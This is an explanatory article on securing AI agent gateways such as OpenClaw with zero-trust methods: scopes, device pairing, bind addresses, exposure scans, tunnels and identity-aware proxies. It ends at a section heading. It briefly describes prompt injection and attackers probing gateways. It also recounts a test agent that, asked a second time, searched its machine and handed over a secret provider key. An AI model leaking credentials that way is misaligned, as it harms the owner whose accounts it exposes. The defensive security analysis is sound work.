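# Zero-trust network access for AI agent gateways: private overlay networks, device pairing and allowlists

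## What an agent gateway is and what zero trust asks of it

An agent gateway is a long-running program that takes instructions from people and devices and passes them to an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, read files, browse the web and send messages. The gateway typically runs around the clock on a home computer or a rented server, and its owner has to be able to reach it by phone from somewhere else. Anyone the gateway accepts can direct an agent with wide powers over the owner's machine and accounts. Zero-trust network access is one way to decide who gets in. It gives verified people on verified devices access to one named service, and it doesn't grant access just because someone is on the right network.

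The best-documented gateway belongs to OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The framework was released in November 2025 as Clawdbot, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026). It was renamed Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, then OpenClaw on 29 January, and collected more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks.

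An agent gateway receives instructions from outside, and the security question is who may give them. The term "AI gateway" often refers to a different kind of product, sold by several companies, that filters, meters or logs an application's outgoing calls to models and tools. An organisation can run both, but filtering outgoing calls does not stop a stranger from connecting to the agent gateway.

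### From a phone to a command

Suppose the owner of an OpenClaw gateway sends it a WhatsApp message from a train, asking it to find last month's invoices on the office computer and put them in one folder. The message first reaches a channel adapter, the part of OpenClaw that handles one messaging platform. The adapter checks whether the sender is on an allowlist (a list of the only identities admitted), works out which conversation the message belongs to, and adds the message to the gateway's queue.

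The agent runtime, the code that runs the model in a loop, picks it up there. Suwansathit and colleagues describe how the runtime builds a prompt from standing instructions, installed "skills" (instruction files that extend the agent) and earlier conversation, then sends it to the language model, often on another company's servers. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run a particular command. The runtime handles some calls itself, such as reading a file or fetching a web page. It sends others back to the gateway to be run elsewhere.

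The office computer in this example is a node, meaning a phone, computer or server connected to the gateway so that the agent can act on it. OpenClaw's *Remote node host (system.run)* describes an arrangement in which the model has no direct connection to that machine and the gateway forwards the command. The node checks the command against its own execution policy and any stored approvals, then runs it either in a container or directly in the machine's shell with full access to files and processes. The output returns by the same route, and the owner reads on the train that the folder is ready.

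According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the default set-up for a single trusted operator runs commands on the gateway's machine or a node without asking a person for approval. The developers call this an intentional choice about user experience and do not count it as a vulnerability. Security therefore depends mostly on the initial check of the sender.

The owner could also have skipped WhatsApp and used OpenClaw's own app or web page, which connects the phone directly to the gateway. The connection goes to a port, a number that identifies which program on a computer should receive incoming traffic. OpenClaw's default port is 18789. The connection uses WebSocket, a protocol that keeps one channel open so that either side can send at any moment. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* gives the default listening address as 127.0.0.1. This is the loopback address, which a computer uses to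 connect to itself and which other machines cannot reach directly. To connect from a phone, the owner must therefore either carry the traffic to loopback through a tunnel or make the gateway listen on another address. OpenClaw's *Network* requires a working authentication method for the second option.

### What a stranger gains

A single port serves the owner's apps, the command line, automations and the nodes. Behind it lies what OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol* calls the full gateway API, covering chat, sessions, models, nodes and approvals among other things. How much of that a given connection can use depends on its scopes, the named permissions attached to it. Five of those listed in OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* matter most:

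| Scope | What a connection holding it can do |
|---|---|
| read | See status, logs, lists and conversations |
| write | Send messages, invoke tools, relay commands to nodes; includes read |
| approvals | Answer requests to approve a command or plugin action |
| pairing | Approve, reject, remove and revoke devices and nodes |
| admin | Change the configuration, install updates; includes all the others |

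A stranger with write access to an OpenClaw gateway can invoke tools directly, without persuading the model to call them. The gateway's tool policy still applies, and a few tools (scheduled jobs and control of the gateway and its nodes) require admin access.

The gateway also stores credentials and conversations on disk. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises owners to assume that anything in the program's state folder may contain secrets or private data. The configuration file can hold the gateway's own access tokens. Other files hold the credentials for messaging accounts, the logins for model providers, and OAuth tokens, which let a program act on an account at another service without its password. Conversation transcripts can include pasted passwords, the contents of files and the output of commands. Any process with access to the file system can read those transcripts, including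 an unsandboxed command that an intruder gets to run under the same user account. A copied key for a model provider keeps working after the intrusion, at the owner's expense, until the owner cancels it.

Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 security advisories (reports of individual flaws) filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The WebSocket interface had the most, with 121, of which 7 were rated critical and 47 high. The code that receives messages from chat platforms came next with 119. Together, these two places where outsiders make contact accounted for just over half of the advisories. The counts partly reflect where researchers chose to look, and much of the messaging total comes from one mistake repeated across fifteen adapters, which identified senders by details that people can change on the chat platform. But the severity ratings for the WebSocket interface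 are hard to explain by researchers' attention alone, and they are a good reason not to rely on the gateway's own login as the only barrier.

### The port, the device and the account

There are three ways to be admitted to a gateway, and each needs its own control.

The first is the network port. Anyone who can open a connection to it can try to authenticate or look for a flaw in the authentication code. The simplest credential is a shared secret, which is a token or password. It is easy to set up, but it admits anyone who has a copy, including a thief.

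An enrolled device is a stronger credential because it uses a pair of keys. The device signs with a private key that never leaves it, and the public key, which can be shared with anyone, can only check those signatures. In OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol handshake*, the gateway first sends a one-time value. The device signs it and returns the signature with its public key and the role and scopes it requests. The role is either node or operator, and an operator is a client trusted to control the gateway. Because the value changes each time, an eavesdropper cannot replay a recorded login. A key new to the gateway normally needs device pairing, a one-time approval that ties the key to a role and a set of permissions.

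A phone enrolled with OpenClaw's standard setup code receives one token for acting as a node and another for acting as an operator. The operator token has read, write and approvals scopes, but not pairing or admin. Under these scopes, someone who steals the phone can put the agent to work but cannot enrol more devices or rewrite the configuration. This limit is weaker wherever the agent can run unsandboxed commands on the gateway's own machine, since a command can edit a configuration file. OpenClaw acknowledges this and describes scopes as a guardrail within one trusted group, unsuitable for keeping hostile users apart.

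Someone using a messaging account never connects to the gateway's port. The message travels through WhatsApp's or Telegram's servers, and the adapter collects it. Even a gateway that listens only on loopback, behind a firewall, still accepts instructions from every account on its messaging allowlist. The owner therefore needs a separate approval for people, called sender pairing, which is a one-time step that lets a particular messaging account instruct the agent.

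*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of entry points, which adds attacker-controlled web pages and documents, and malicious skills, to messaging channels and impersonated devices. Controls on who may connect do not stop attacks through pages, documents and skills, because the attacker's text arrives inside something the agent reads while working. That text can make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's, which is known as prompt injection.

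### Where zero trust came from

For decades, network security relied on a firewall that separated the inside from the outside, and a machine on the inside could reach most of what was there. In *No More Chewy Centers*, Kindervag (2010), then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, compared such networks to an M&M, hard on the outside and soft within. He proposed dropping the distinction between trusted and untrusted networks, securing every resource regardless of location, giving each user the least access the job needs, and inspecting and logging all traffic. The phrase "zero trust" is older than his report. Virtualization Review's *After Vendor Hype, Forrester Publishes Its Own Definition of 'Zero Trust'* (2022) repeats an attribution of the phrase to Stephen Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis.

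Google rebuilt its network after Operation Aurora, a 2009 cyberattack. Ward (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, announced that the company was eliminating its privileged intranet and moving its internal applications to the internet. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp*, described the replacement, in which each request went through a gateway that consulted a central engine, which evaluated the user, the device and the device's condition.

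Keeping an agent gateway on a private network is consistent with Google's example. Under zero trust, network location is never sufficient for access, but it can still be one barrier among several. Google also put purpose-built proxies in front of its applications and had the resources of a large company to maintain them. An owner who exposes an agent gateway directly to the internet relies only on the gateway's own login code, which has the record described above.

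### The seven tenets

The standard reference is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-207. It gives two reasons why position on a network no longer counts as proof of trustworthiness. First, with remote staff, personal devices and cloud services, an organisation no longer has a single boundary to defend. Second, an intruder who gets past a boundary can move from machine to machine unhindered. Both reasons hold for a household, where the gateway may share a Wi-Fi network with a guest's laptop and a television that hasn't been updated in years.

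Their seven tenets, in plain words:

1. Everything that holds data or does computing is a resource to protect, including a personal phone if it can reach the rest.
2. All communication gets the same protection wherever it starts. A request from inside the network has to meet the same requirements as one from outside.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege that the task needs. Getting into one thing does not open the next.
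4. A policy decides each case on current facts, such as who is asking, from what device, with what software, when and from where.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of its devices and treats an unpatched or compromised one differently.
6. Authentication and authorisation come before access, and the system repeats them as circumstances change.
7. The organisation collects data on devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve its policy.

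Rose and colleagues call these tenets an ideal and accept that few organisations will fully meet all of them. They wrote for enterprises with staff to manage devices. An individual with one gateway can encrypt every connection and limit each device's permissions, but will find it much harder to meet the fifth tenet, which requires monitoring device security. Google's system drew on more than fifteen sources of data about each device and could reserve its higher levels of trust for encrypted machines with current patches. An OpenClaw client reports its platform and version in the handshake, and the gateway has no other evidence for either.

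OpenClaw's design makes an exception to the second tenet. The gateway can automatically approve a new device that connects over loopback, while devices on the local network or on an overlay network (a private encrypted network among chosen devices, carried over the ordinary internet) need explicit approval. Trusting a loopback connection because of its location is defensible, since a person who can already run programs on the machine under the owner's account has little left to gain, but only as long as the gateway can distinguish a local connection from a remote one forwarded by another program.

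### Who decides and who enforces

In zero trust, a policy decision point decides whether a given person on a given device may use a given resource. A policy enforcement point in the path of the traffic then opens, monitors or cuts the connection accordingly. Rose and colleagues compare the pair to an airport checkpoint, beyond which everyone in the departure area counts as screened. They call the area beyond the checkpoint the implicit trust zone and want it to be as small as possible, because an enforcement point cannot apply policy to what happens beyond it.

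On an agent gateway the two points appear in several places. For a direct connection the gateway does both jobs: it decides during the handshake which role and scopes to grant, and enforces the decision by checking later requests against them. For a chat message, the allowlist supplies the decision and the channel adapter enforces it by dropping messages from anyone else. An overlay network adds another pair in front of the port. Its coordination server, the service that tells the member devices each other's public keys, addresses and access rules, takes the deciding role, and software on each device enforces the rules by refusing traffic that they do not permit. This comes close to a deployment that NIST describes, with an agent program on the user's device and a gateway component directly in front of the resource. (In NIST's vocabulary "gateway" means only that front component. An agent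 gateway is also the thing that needs protecting.)

In OpenClaw, the trust zone behind all of these checks is large by default and includes the agent, its tools, its stored credentials and the connected nodes. OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway, meaning one person or a team whose members trust each other. Its developers warn that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority. Unless the owner changes the settings, any agent running outside a sandbox can also read and search the conversations of every other agent on the gateway, including other users' conversations. An owner can shrink the zone with sandboxes, narrower tool permissions and approval prompts on nodes. For people who do not trust each other, the developers recommend separate gateways, ideally on separate machines.

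OpenClaw's developers put their defences in a fixed order: identity first, scope next, model last. Identity covers who can talk to the agent, which is controlled through pairing and allowlists. "Scope" here is broader than the connection permissions in the table above. It covers everywhere the agent can act, including which group chats it answers in, which tools it has and which devices it may use. The model comes last because the developers assume that someone will manage to manipulate it, so they want as little as possible to depend on its judgement. They reason that most failures involve no clever exploit, only that "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". Putting identity first is right for that kind of failure, because a refused sender never reaches the model. It helps less when an admitted sender forwards harmful text in good faith, because the damage then depends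 on how much the owner has allowed the agent to do.

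## How gateways become reachable by strangers

Whether a stranger can connect to a gateway depends first on its bind address, the address on which a program accepts connections. A computer usually has several addresses: loopback, one on the local network, perhaps one on an overlay network and, on a rented server, often a public one. Other machines can't connect directly to a program bound to loopback, while a program bound to 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on every address the machine has.

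The effect of binding a gateway to 0.0.0.0 depends on where the machine is. At home, the router normally blocks connections that start outside, so only devices on the home network can reach the gateway. On a cloud server with a public address and no firewall, anyone on the internet can reach it.

### The disputed default

Published accounts disagree about OpenClaw's default listening address. SiliconANGLE (2026), covering research by the security-ratings company SecurityScorecard on 9 February, reported that the program listens on all interfaces by default, and HEAL Security carried the same claim. But Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, with data from 31 January, gives the default as local listening on port 18789. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, an account of scans by the security company Bitsight between 27 January and 8 February, describes a setup program that asked the owner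 to choose a bind mode, with options that included loopback and LAN, which meant 0.0.0.0.

OpenClaw's documentation as of October 2026 explains most of the conflict. Its *Network exposure* page gives loopback as the default on ordinary hosts, and 0.0.0.0 when the gateway detects that it is running in a container (a packaged program with its own file system and network address). The claim is therefore right only for containers, since on an ordinary installation someone had to choose LAN mode. The container rule may be newer than the February reports, but even then a gateway in a container usually had to listen beyond loopback to be reachable from outside the container. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, likewise attribute exposure to misconfigured containers, cloud hosting or the user's own choice.

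GitLab's *GHSA-qw99-grcx-4pvm* (2026), an advisory dated 17 February, describes a bug in OpenClaw's helper for the Chrome extension. The code treated 0.0.0.0 as a loopback address, so the helper could accept connections on every interface if the configuration contained that address.

### From a private address to a public one

Many owners exposed their gateways on purpose so they could reach them from anywhere. In the usual sequence, according to Cruz, the owner rents a cheap cloud server, as online influencers recommended, chooses LAN mode and opens the control page from home. In the versions of early 2026, the page then didn't work because the browser blocked the device check on pages served without encryption. The error message named a setting that turned the check off, and some owners used it. Others installed a reverse proxy, a web server that passes requests to another program, on the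 same machine. The gateway stayed on loopback while the proxy accepted connections from the internet. By October 2026, the control page could create a device key over an unencrypted connection, so owners had less reason to disable the check, although the password was still sent unencrypted.

A container can expose a gateway with less deliberate effort. Nothing outside a container can reach its loopback address, so a program inside must listen on another address before the host can forward traffic to it, which is why the container default is 0.0.0.0. This setting alone does not open the gateway to the internet. OpenClaw's standalone image publishes no port on the host, so only neighbouring containers, or machines with a route to the container's address, can connect. But if the owner runs the container in host-networking mode, it uses the host's own addresses, and 0.0.0.0 then includes the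 public one.

The usual way to reach a program in a container is to publish a port, which makes Docker, the most common container software, forward a port on the host to the program. Docker accepts these connections on all of the host's addresses unless the owner specifies one. The connections can also bypass the host's firewall. UFW, a popular Linux firewall tool, mainly filters traffic addressed to the host itself, but Docker redirects packets for a published port into the container, so the rules for forwarded traffic apply instead. An owner can therefore block port 18789 in UFW, see the rule listed as active, and still have the port open to everyone.

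OpenClaw's developers advise adding the block to a rule list called DOCKER-USER, which Linux consults before Docker's own accept rules. They warn that IPv6 traffic needs a separate rule, and that a rule naming a network interface can silently fail on a server where the interface has a different name. Publishing the port only on the host's loopback address is a simpler precaution.

Port forwarding on a home router has a similar effect. The owner sets the router to pass connections on a chosen port to the gateway's machine, so the router no longer shields the machine on that port. This seems to account for few of the exposed gateways. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, looked up 2,500 of the addresses it had found and traced 98.6% of them to cloud or hosting companies. Only 20 belonged to ordinary internet providers' networks.

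A tunnel can make a gateway public even when the gateway listens only on loopback. Tailscale, whose software builds overlay networks, has a Serve feature that exposes a local service to devices on the owner's private network and a Funnel feature that exposes it to the public internet. OpenClaw keeps the gateway on loopback with either feature, so an owner who checks only the bind address will not notice if Funnel is running instead of Serve. OpenClaw's protected routes reject Funnel traffic if the gateway has no authentication, which reduces the harm from this mistake.

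OpenClaw's discovery feature, which starts automatically on Macs, broadcasts the gateway's port to nearby devices, so strangers on the local network may not need to search for it. In the optional full mode, the broadcast includes the host name and a file path that reveals the owner's username.

### Counting exposed gateways

Several companies scan the whole public internet and sell what they find. To count OpenClaw gateways, they request a web page from each address and look for something distinctive in the reply. Censys searched for the control page's titles under the project's two earlier names, while Hunt.io searched for all three names. Bitsight probed only port 18789, but it repeated the scan daily for thirteen days and added up the distinct instances.

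SecurityScorecard ran a public dashboard that it updated every fifteen minutes, according to its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. The press therefore quoted different numbers from it within days, first in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and then in Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026).

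Later figures come from Censys's data. For *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), CyberDesserts queried the Censys database for the software's fingerprint on four ports. Pogorelec's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) and Sabin's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026) reported numbers from Censys's annual report.

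| Date in 2026 | Source | What the count covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Control pages under the two earlier names | 21,639 |
| Published 3 February | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | Control pages under all three names, on any port | About 17,500 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Distinct instances on port 18789, cumulative | Over 30,000 |
| Early February | Infosecurity Magazine | SecurityScorecard's dashboard | 40,214 on 28,663 addresses |
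| Published 12 February | Constantinescu | SecurityScorecard, later count | Over 135,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Software fingerprint in Censys's data, four ports | 63,070 |
| 7 April | Pogorelec | Control panels in Censys's scans | 85,478 |
| Published 13 October | Sabin | Control panels in Censys's annual report | Over 54,000 |

Much of the spread in these counts comes from how they were made. A running total like Bitsight's includes gateways that had already gone offline by the last day. One address can host several instances, as in SecurityScorecard's data. The choice of port matters even more. Hunt.io found 47.3% of its instances on the default port, 18789, so a scan of that port alone would have missed about half. Another 30.1% were on port 80 and 18.9% on port 443, the standard web ports, where a reverse proxy would typically listen. A search of Hunt.io's database for page titles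 on any port returned 17,590 results, while a search for an exact match of the page's contents on OpenClaw's usual ports returned 6,801.

The jump to 135,000 was so quick that it probably came more from wider scanning than from new installations. Constantinescu noted that lower counts had appeared the same day. SecurityScorecard attributed its rising numbers to adoption, which was fast, as Censys had seen only two exposed panels on 11 January.

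CyberDesserts compared the February and March figures and reported a fall of roughly 53%, which it took as a sign that owners were closing their ports. But the two figures came from companies using different methods, and Censys's own figure was back up to 85,478 a week later. The drop from 85,478 to about 54,000 is better evidence of a decline, since both numbers come from Censys. Censys does revise its counts, however. Its July preview put exposed AI software in October 2025 at about 183,000 addresses, and its final report put it at 164,088. A correction of a tenth would not erase a fall of more than a third, provided that Censys identified the panels the same way both times. The report's total for all AI software dates from July, so its OpenClaw figure may also describe the summer, and the number exposed in December could be quite different.

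Another figure, 500,000, comes from a live search of Censys's data. According to Claw Times, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran the search during an interview at the RSAC 2026 conference. Li and colleagues repeat the figure, which is almost six times Censys's own April count. It is a poor basis for estimating exposure without a query that others can rerun.

All of these scans can also miss gateways. Censys notes that many owners reportedly used Cloudflare tunnels, and that nobody had published a count of them. A tunnelled gateway may respond only to requests that use its hostname, so a scan of IP addresses would miss it.

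### A login page is not an open door

OpenClaw's gateway sends its control page, including the title that scanners read, before anyone logs in. To do anything with the agent, the visitor's browser must open a WebSocket connection and authenticate. Censys found that most of the instances it saw in January required a token. The counts in the table do not separate these from gateways that would have admitted anyone.

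Some gateways would probably have let a stranger in. Before the first release under the name OpenClaw, owners could run the gateway without authentication. The developers removed that option in late January, but Bitsight saw the number of instances of Moltbot, an older version, continue to rise afterwards. The October documentation still refers to an authentication mode called "none", so the option seems to have survived or returned in some form. Other gateways had tokens too weak to protect them. Cruz set one to the single letter "a" and the gateway accepted it. OpenClaw now rejects blank values and published examples at startup, and its security audit warns about tokens shorter than 24 characters.

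A strong token does not help if it leaks or if an attacker can bypass the login through one of the many flaws in the WebSocket interface. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes CVE-2026-25253, a flaw that could leak the token because a crafted link made OpenClaw send it to an attacker. Estimates of how many exposed gateways had known flaws vary as much as the counts do. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 63% of deployments were vulnerable, while SecurityScorecard's own article put it at 35.4%. The 12,812 instances reportedly open to remote code execution, where an attacker runs commands on the machine, make up 32% of the 40,214.

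### Open tool servers

Some agent software has no login step by default. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024, lets an agent discover and use tools on a server, such as a database query or a shell command. The protocol does not require authentication. For *MCP Servers on the Internet*, Censys built a probe that completes the protocol's opening exchange and requests the list of tools without running any. By 28 April 2026, four days after it began looking, Censys had found 12,520 services on 8,758 addresses. By 6 May it had found over 21,000 services, though much of the increase may come from the new scan reaching servers that were already online. Earlier surveys found fewer servers. Goldberg counted 1,862 in *Exposing the Unseen*, and SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reported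 that Bitsight had found roughly 1,000 with no authorisation.

Censys counted almost seven times as many OpenClaw panels as MCP services that April, but the MCP services are more worrying per machine. The MCP probe got past the point where an OpenClaw gateway would normally require a token. About 90 of the MCP servers offered tools with names such as "run_command". One server, called mac-bridge, appeared to run on somebody's laptop and offered a command shell and access to the clipboard through a Tailscale address. Censys could reach it from the public internet, so its owner may well have confused a public tunnel with a private one.

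A stranger who can see a server's tools may not be able to use them. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* notes that a well-built server can show its tools to everyone and still reject unauthorised calls. All 119 servers in Goldberg's sample listed their tools without authentication, but this doesn't show how many would have run them for a stranger. Some servers are also decoys. Censys concluded that one apparently full of a company's production keys was most likely a honeypot, a system that researchers set up to attract and record attackers.

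By one account, MCP software did have the default that reporters attributed to OpenClaw. Durner's *Security Vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Servers* cites researchers who found that the official Python kit for building these servers made them listen on 0.0.0.0 by default. The researchers found 104 exposed servers by scanning only part of the internet.

### Attempts and confirmed break-ins

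Attackers look for exposed gateways. Cruz quotes the operators of a honeypot on port 18789, who saw the first probes "within minutes". Some attackers tried prompt injection. The more skilled ones ignored the model and connected directly to the WebSocket interface, where they tried to bypass authentication, downgrade the protocol and run commands. Every method they called existed in OpenClaw's code, which suggests they had studied it.

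CyberDesserts found 9,993 addresses probing port 18789 on 31 March in data from GreyNoise, a company that records internet scanning. GreyNoise classified 3,282 of them as malicious. Software other than OpenClaw also uses that port, so not all of this traffic was aimed at OpenClaw. In *Scanning for AI Models*, Bruneau (2026) reported requests for OpenClaw's secrets file that began on 10 March, all from a single address. Those requests would succeed only if a web server had published the owner's private files, which is a different mistake from exposing the gateway.

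There is much less evidence of successful break-ins than of exposure. Çelebi (2026) wrote in April that hackers were "compromising more than 28,000 systems worldwide", but that number matches SecurityScorecard's count of 28,663 addresses with a reachable control panel. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A*, repeats Censys's caution that exposure alone does not prove a system is vulnerable or compromised. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breach activity. Someone could have broken in through OpenClaw, but the machine or its address could equally have been linked to breaches before OpenClaw was installed. HEAL Security describes a later SecurityScorecard finding that 33.8% of the exposed infrastructure correlated with known attackers, and acknowledges that attackers may have been running some of the gateways themselves.

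The OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports confirmed exploitation and data breaches. Its summary is AI-generated and identifies no victim or method of entry. Claw Times connects OpenClaw's weak central management to a seller's post of 22 February on BreachForums, a site where criminals trade stolen data and access. The post is worth investigating, but it does not establish that an exposed gateway was the way in.

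The academic evidence does not show how often strangers got into gateways. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), an October study of OpenClaw security reports, found that access failures were the largest group, at 35.3% of the weaknesses it classified. But that group combines exposed gateways with weak authentication, permissive defaults and agents that exceeded their permissions.

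The scarcity of confirmed cases is not very reassuring, because a home user might never find out that their gateway had carried out a stranger's commands. An intruder would also need little skill after getting in. When Cruz asked Bitsight's own test agent for its configuration file, the reply left out the secret key for the model provider. He asked again, and the agent searched the machine until it found the key.

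## Choosing how people and devices connect

The owner of an agent gateway can reach it remotely without opening its port to the internet. One way is SSH, the standard encrypted method of logging in to another computer, which can also carry other programs' traffic. Another is an identity-aware proxy, a server that checks who the user is before forwarding a request to the gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* lists five arrangements and advises owners to choose the narrowest one that meets their needs.

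| Arrangement | Who can send the gateway a packet | Who checks identity | Third party to trust | What one mistake exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback with an SSH tunnel | People with an SSH login on the machine | The SSH server, then the gateway | None, apart from any hosting company | A stolen SSH key usually gives a command shell on the whole machine |
| Loopback behind an overlay's own proxy | Devices that the overlay's rules admit | The overlay, then the gateway | The overlay's operator and its login provider | A public tunnel in place of the private one puts the gateway's login on the internet |
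| Direct bind to a private network | Any device on that network that the firewall allows | The gateway, plus the overlay if the network is one | Whoever runs the network | A forwarded port or an infected device reaches the gateway's login |
| Identity-aware proxy | Only the proxy, which itself answers anyone | The identity provider and the proxy | The identity provider, and the proxy's operator if another company hosts it | A forged header or an unguarded route can admit an impostor |
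| Public port | Anyone on the internet | The gateway alone | None | A leaked token or a login flaw opens the gateway to everyone |

Programs on the gateway's own machine can connect in all five arrangements. OpenClaw's developers reserve public access for "rare, high-risk deployments", and even then require an identity-aware proxy, encryption, rate limits, strict allowlists and sandboxes for every session except the main one. An owner who follows that advice ends up with the fourth arrangement, and a public port without those protections is best treated as a mistake.

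### Tunnels and private networks

An SSH tunnel makes a remote gateway look like a local one. In OpenClaw's *Remote gateway setup*, SSH listens on a port on the owner's laptop, the OpenClaw app connects to that port, and SSH carries the traffic to the gateway's port on the other machine. *Remote access* calls this "the universal fallback". It works wherever the owner can log in by SSH, without involving another company.

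However, an SSH key normally also opens a command shell, which is much more than access to one service, unless an administrator restricts the key to forwarding a single port. If the gateway is at home, the owner must also make the SSH port reachable from outside. This replaces one public port with another, although SSH software is older and far better tested. Someone has to keep the tunnel running, which is awkward on a phone. Because the traffic arrives over loopback, the gateway may wrongly treat the remote laptop as a local client.

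Tailscale's Serve feature also leaves the gateway on loopback, but the phone or laptop connects through the overlay network. Tailscale's software on the gateway's machine receives the connection, provides HTTPS, and passes the request on with the user's login name in a header, a line of text sent with a web request. According to OpenClaw's *Tailscale*, the gateway checks that name against the user that the local Tailscale program returns for the sender's overlay address. It accepts such logins only on a separate listener that it opens for Tailscale, so no one can log in by sending a copied header to the ordinary port.

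This login covers little beyond the control page's WebSocket connection. Requests to the HTTP interfaces, including the one that invokes tools directly, still need the gateway's token or password. A browser that has a device key can skip the usual pairing step once the lookup has confirmed its user, so someone who stole the owner's Tailscale account could enrol a browser without knowing the gateway's token. The feature also relies on every program on the gateway's machine being trustworthy. An owner who doubts this can turn the feature off and require a token.

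With a direct bind, the gateway itself listens on an overlay or local network address. This suits a closed network of known devices, and on a local network it needs no outside company. With a Tailscale bind, if the overlay is not running when the gateway starts, the gateway listens only on loopback, so the owner loses remote access but the gateway does not become public. The overlay encrypts traffic between devices, but an ordinary home network may not, and then anyone who can intercept the connection can read the shared secret. OpenClaw recommends Serve over a local-network bind and tells owners who need a local-network bind to limit the port to a short list of source addresses.

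### Inside an identity-aware proxy

Staff at an organisation usually log in through an identity provider, a service such as Okta or Google Workspace that handles accounts for many applications. An identity-aware proxy sends each new visitor to that service. OpenClaw's *Trusted proxy auth* describes a mode in which the gateway leaves authentication to the proxy and reads the user's name from a header.

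iximiuz Labs' *Harden Access to OpenClaw with Pomerium* shows the process on a single host. Its author, Nick Taylor, works for Pomerium, the company that makes the proxy.

1. The browser requests the gateway's page, and Pomerium redirects it to a login page.
2. After the login, Pomerium checks its policy for that route. The tutorial's policy admits one email address.
3. Pomerium forwards the request with the user's email address in one header and a signed statement of identity in another.
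4. OpenClaw checks that the request came from Pomerium's fixed network address and that both headers are present. If the owner has set a list of permitted users, it checks that as well.

A client can send any header, including the one the gateway uses to identify the user. If the proxy passes that header through unchanged, a contractor who has logged in with their own account can put the administrator's email address in it, and the gateway will treat them as the administrator. The proxy must therefore delete or overwrite every identity header that the client supplies.

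The header that records the client's network address needs the same treatment. The web server nginx can either replace the header's value with the address the connection came from or append that address to whatever the client sent. OpenClaw marks appending as bad because it preserves a value that the client may have invented.

According to OpenClaw's documentation, the gateway checks only that a required header is present and not blank, and does not verify Pomerium's signature. A program that took over the proxy's address could therefore fill the header with any text. This contradicts Taylor's argument that an impostor on the container network would still have to produce a statement signed by Pomerium. Taylor's other advice, to keep untrusted containers off that network, is therefore essential.

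The proxy must also be the only route to the gateway's port. The gateway rejects identity headers from unlisted addresses, but OpenClaw accepts a paired device's own credential separately from the proxy's login. If there were a second route, someone the company has locked out at the identity provider could use a paired device to get back in. The firewall should block everything except the proxy, and the gateway's list of trusted addresses should contain only the proxy's address, not a whole subnet.

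OpenClaw refuses to start in this mode if the owner has also configured a shared token, because the token would let callers on the same machine bypass the proxy's login. By default, it also rejects identity headers that arrive over loopback, since any local program could write them. An owner who runs the proxy on the gateway's machine can override this, but then has to trust every local process as much as the proxy.

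A proxied request to the gateway's HTTP interfaces normally gets the full default set of permissions, including admin, if its header lists no scopes. Taylor's configuration explicitly lists admin for everyone its policy admits, which is reasonable for one owner but dangerous for a team that copies it. On a WebSocket connection from the control page, the same header can only reduce a user's permissions.

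That restriction has failed before. *OpenClaw's Trusted-proxy Control UI sessions retain privileged scopes without device identity*, an entry in the OSV database of open-source flaws, describes sessions that could keep self-declared privileged scopes. OpenClaw version 2026.3.22 fixed the flaw.

### Checking again during a session

Login checks a user once, but a session may last for hours. To show what happens when access ends mid-session, Taylor opened an SSH session through Pomerium and then changed the permitted email address in the policy. Pomerium disconnected him. When he made the same change to the web route and refreshed the page, he got an error instead of the control page.

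The web test is less conclusive than the SSH test. The control page uses a WebSocket, but refreshing the page makes a new request, so the test does not show whether Pomerium would have closed a WebSocket that was already open. OpenClaw warns that existing connections must be explicitly revoked or disconnected. An administrator who removes someone at the proxy should assume that the person's open session continues until somebody ends it at the gateway.

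In *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST SP 1800-35), Borchert, Howell and colleagues (2025) describe 19 laboratory systems that NIST built with 24 technology companies. They consider it fundamental to check the user, the user's device and the machine that hosts the resource, both before access and periodically during it. They consider health checks on both machines highly desirable.

Two of their early systems refused access unless the user's device passed a health check, which they repeated during the session. Repeated failures would "eventually" end the session, so an intruder could keep access for some time. Neither system checked the machine hosting the resource, so a user with a fully patched laptop could still be connected to a compromised server. This would be a serious gap for an agent gateway, because the host machine stores the agent's credentials and usually runs its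 commands.

Health checks also depended on products exchanging information. In another system, the tool that discovered devices on the network could detect a problem with a laptop but could not report it to the device-management software, so the login service might never receive that information. Borchert and colleagues found that separate decision points typically do not share information about risky users and devices. A proxied agent gateway has at least two decision points, each with its own records of who may connect, so a person removed from the proxy's records may still have a device listed in the gateway's.

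### Overlay or proxy

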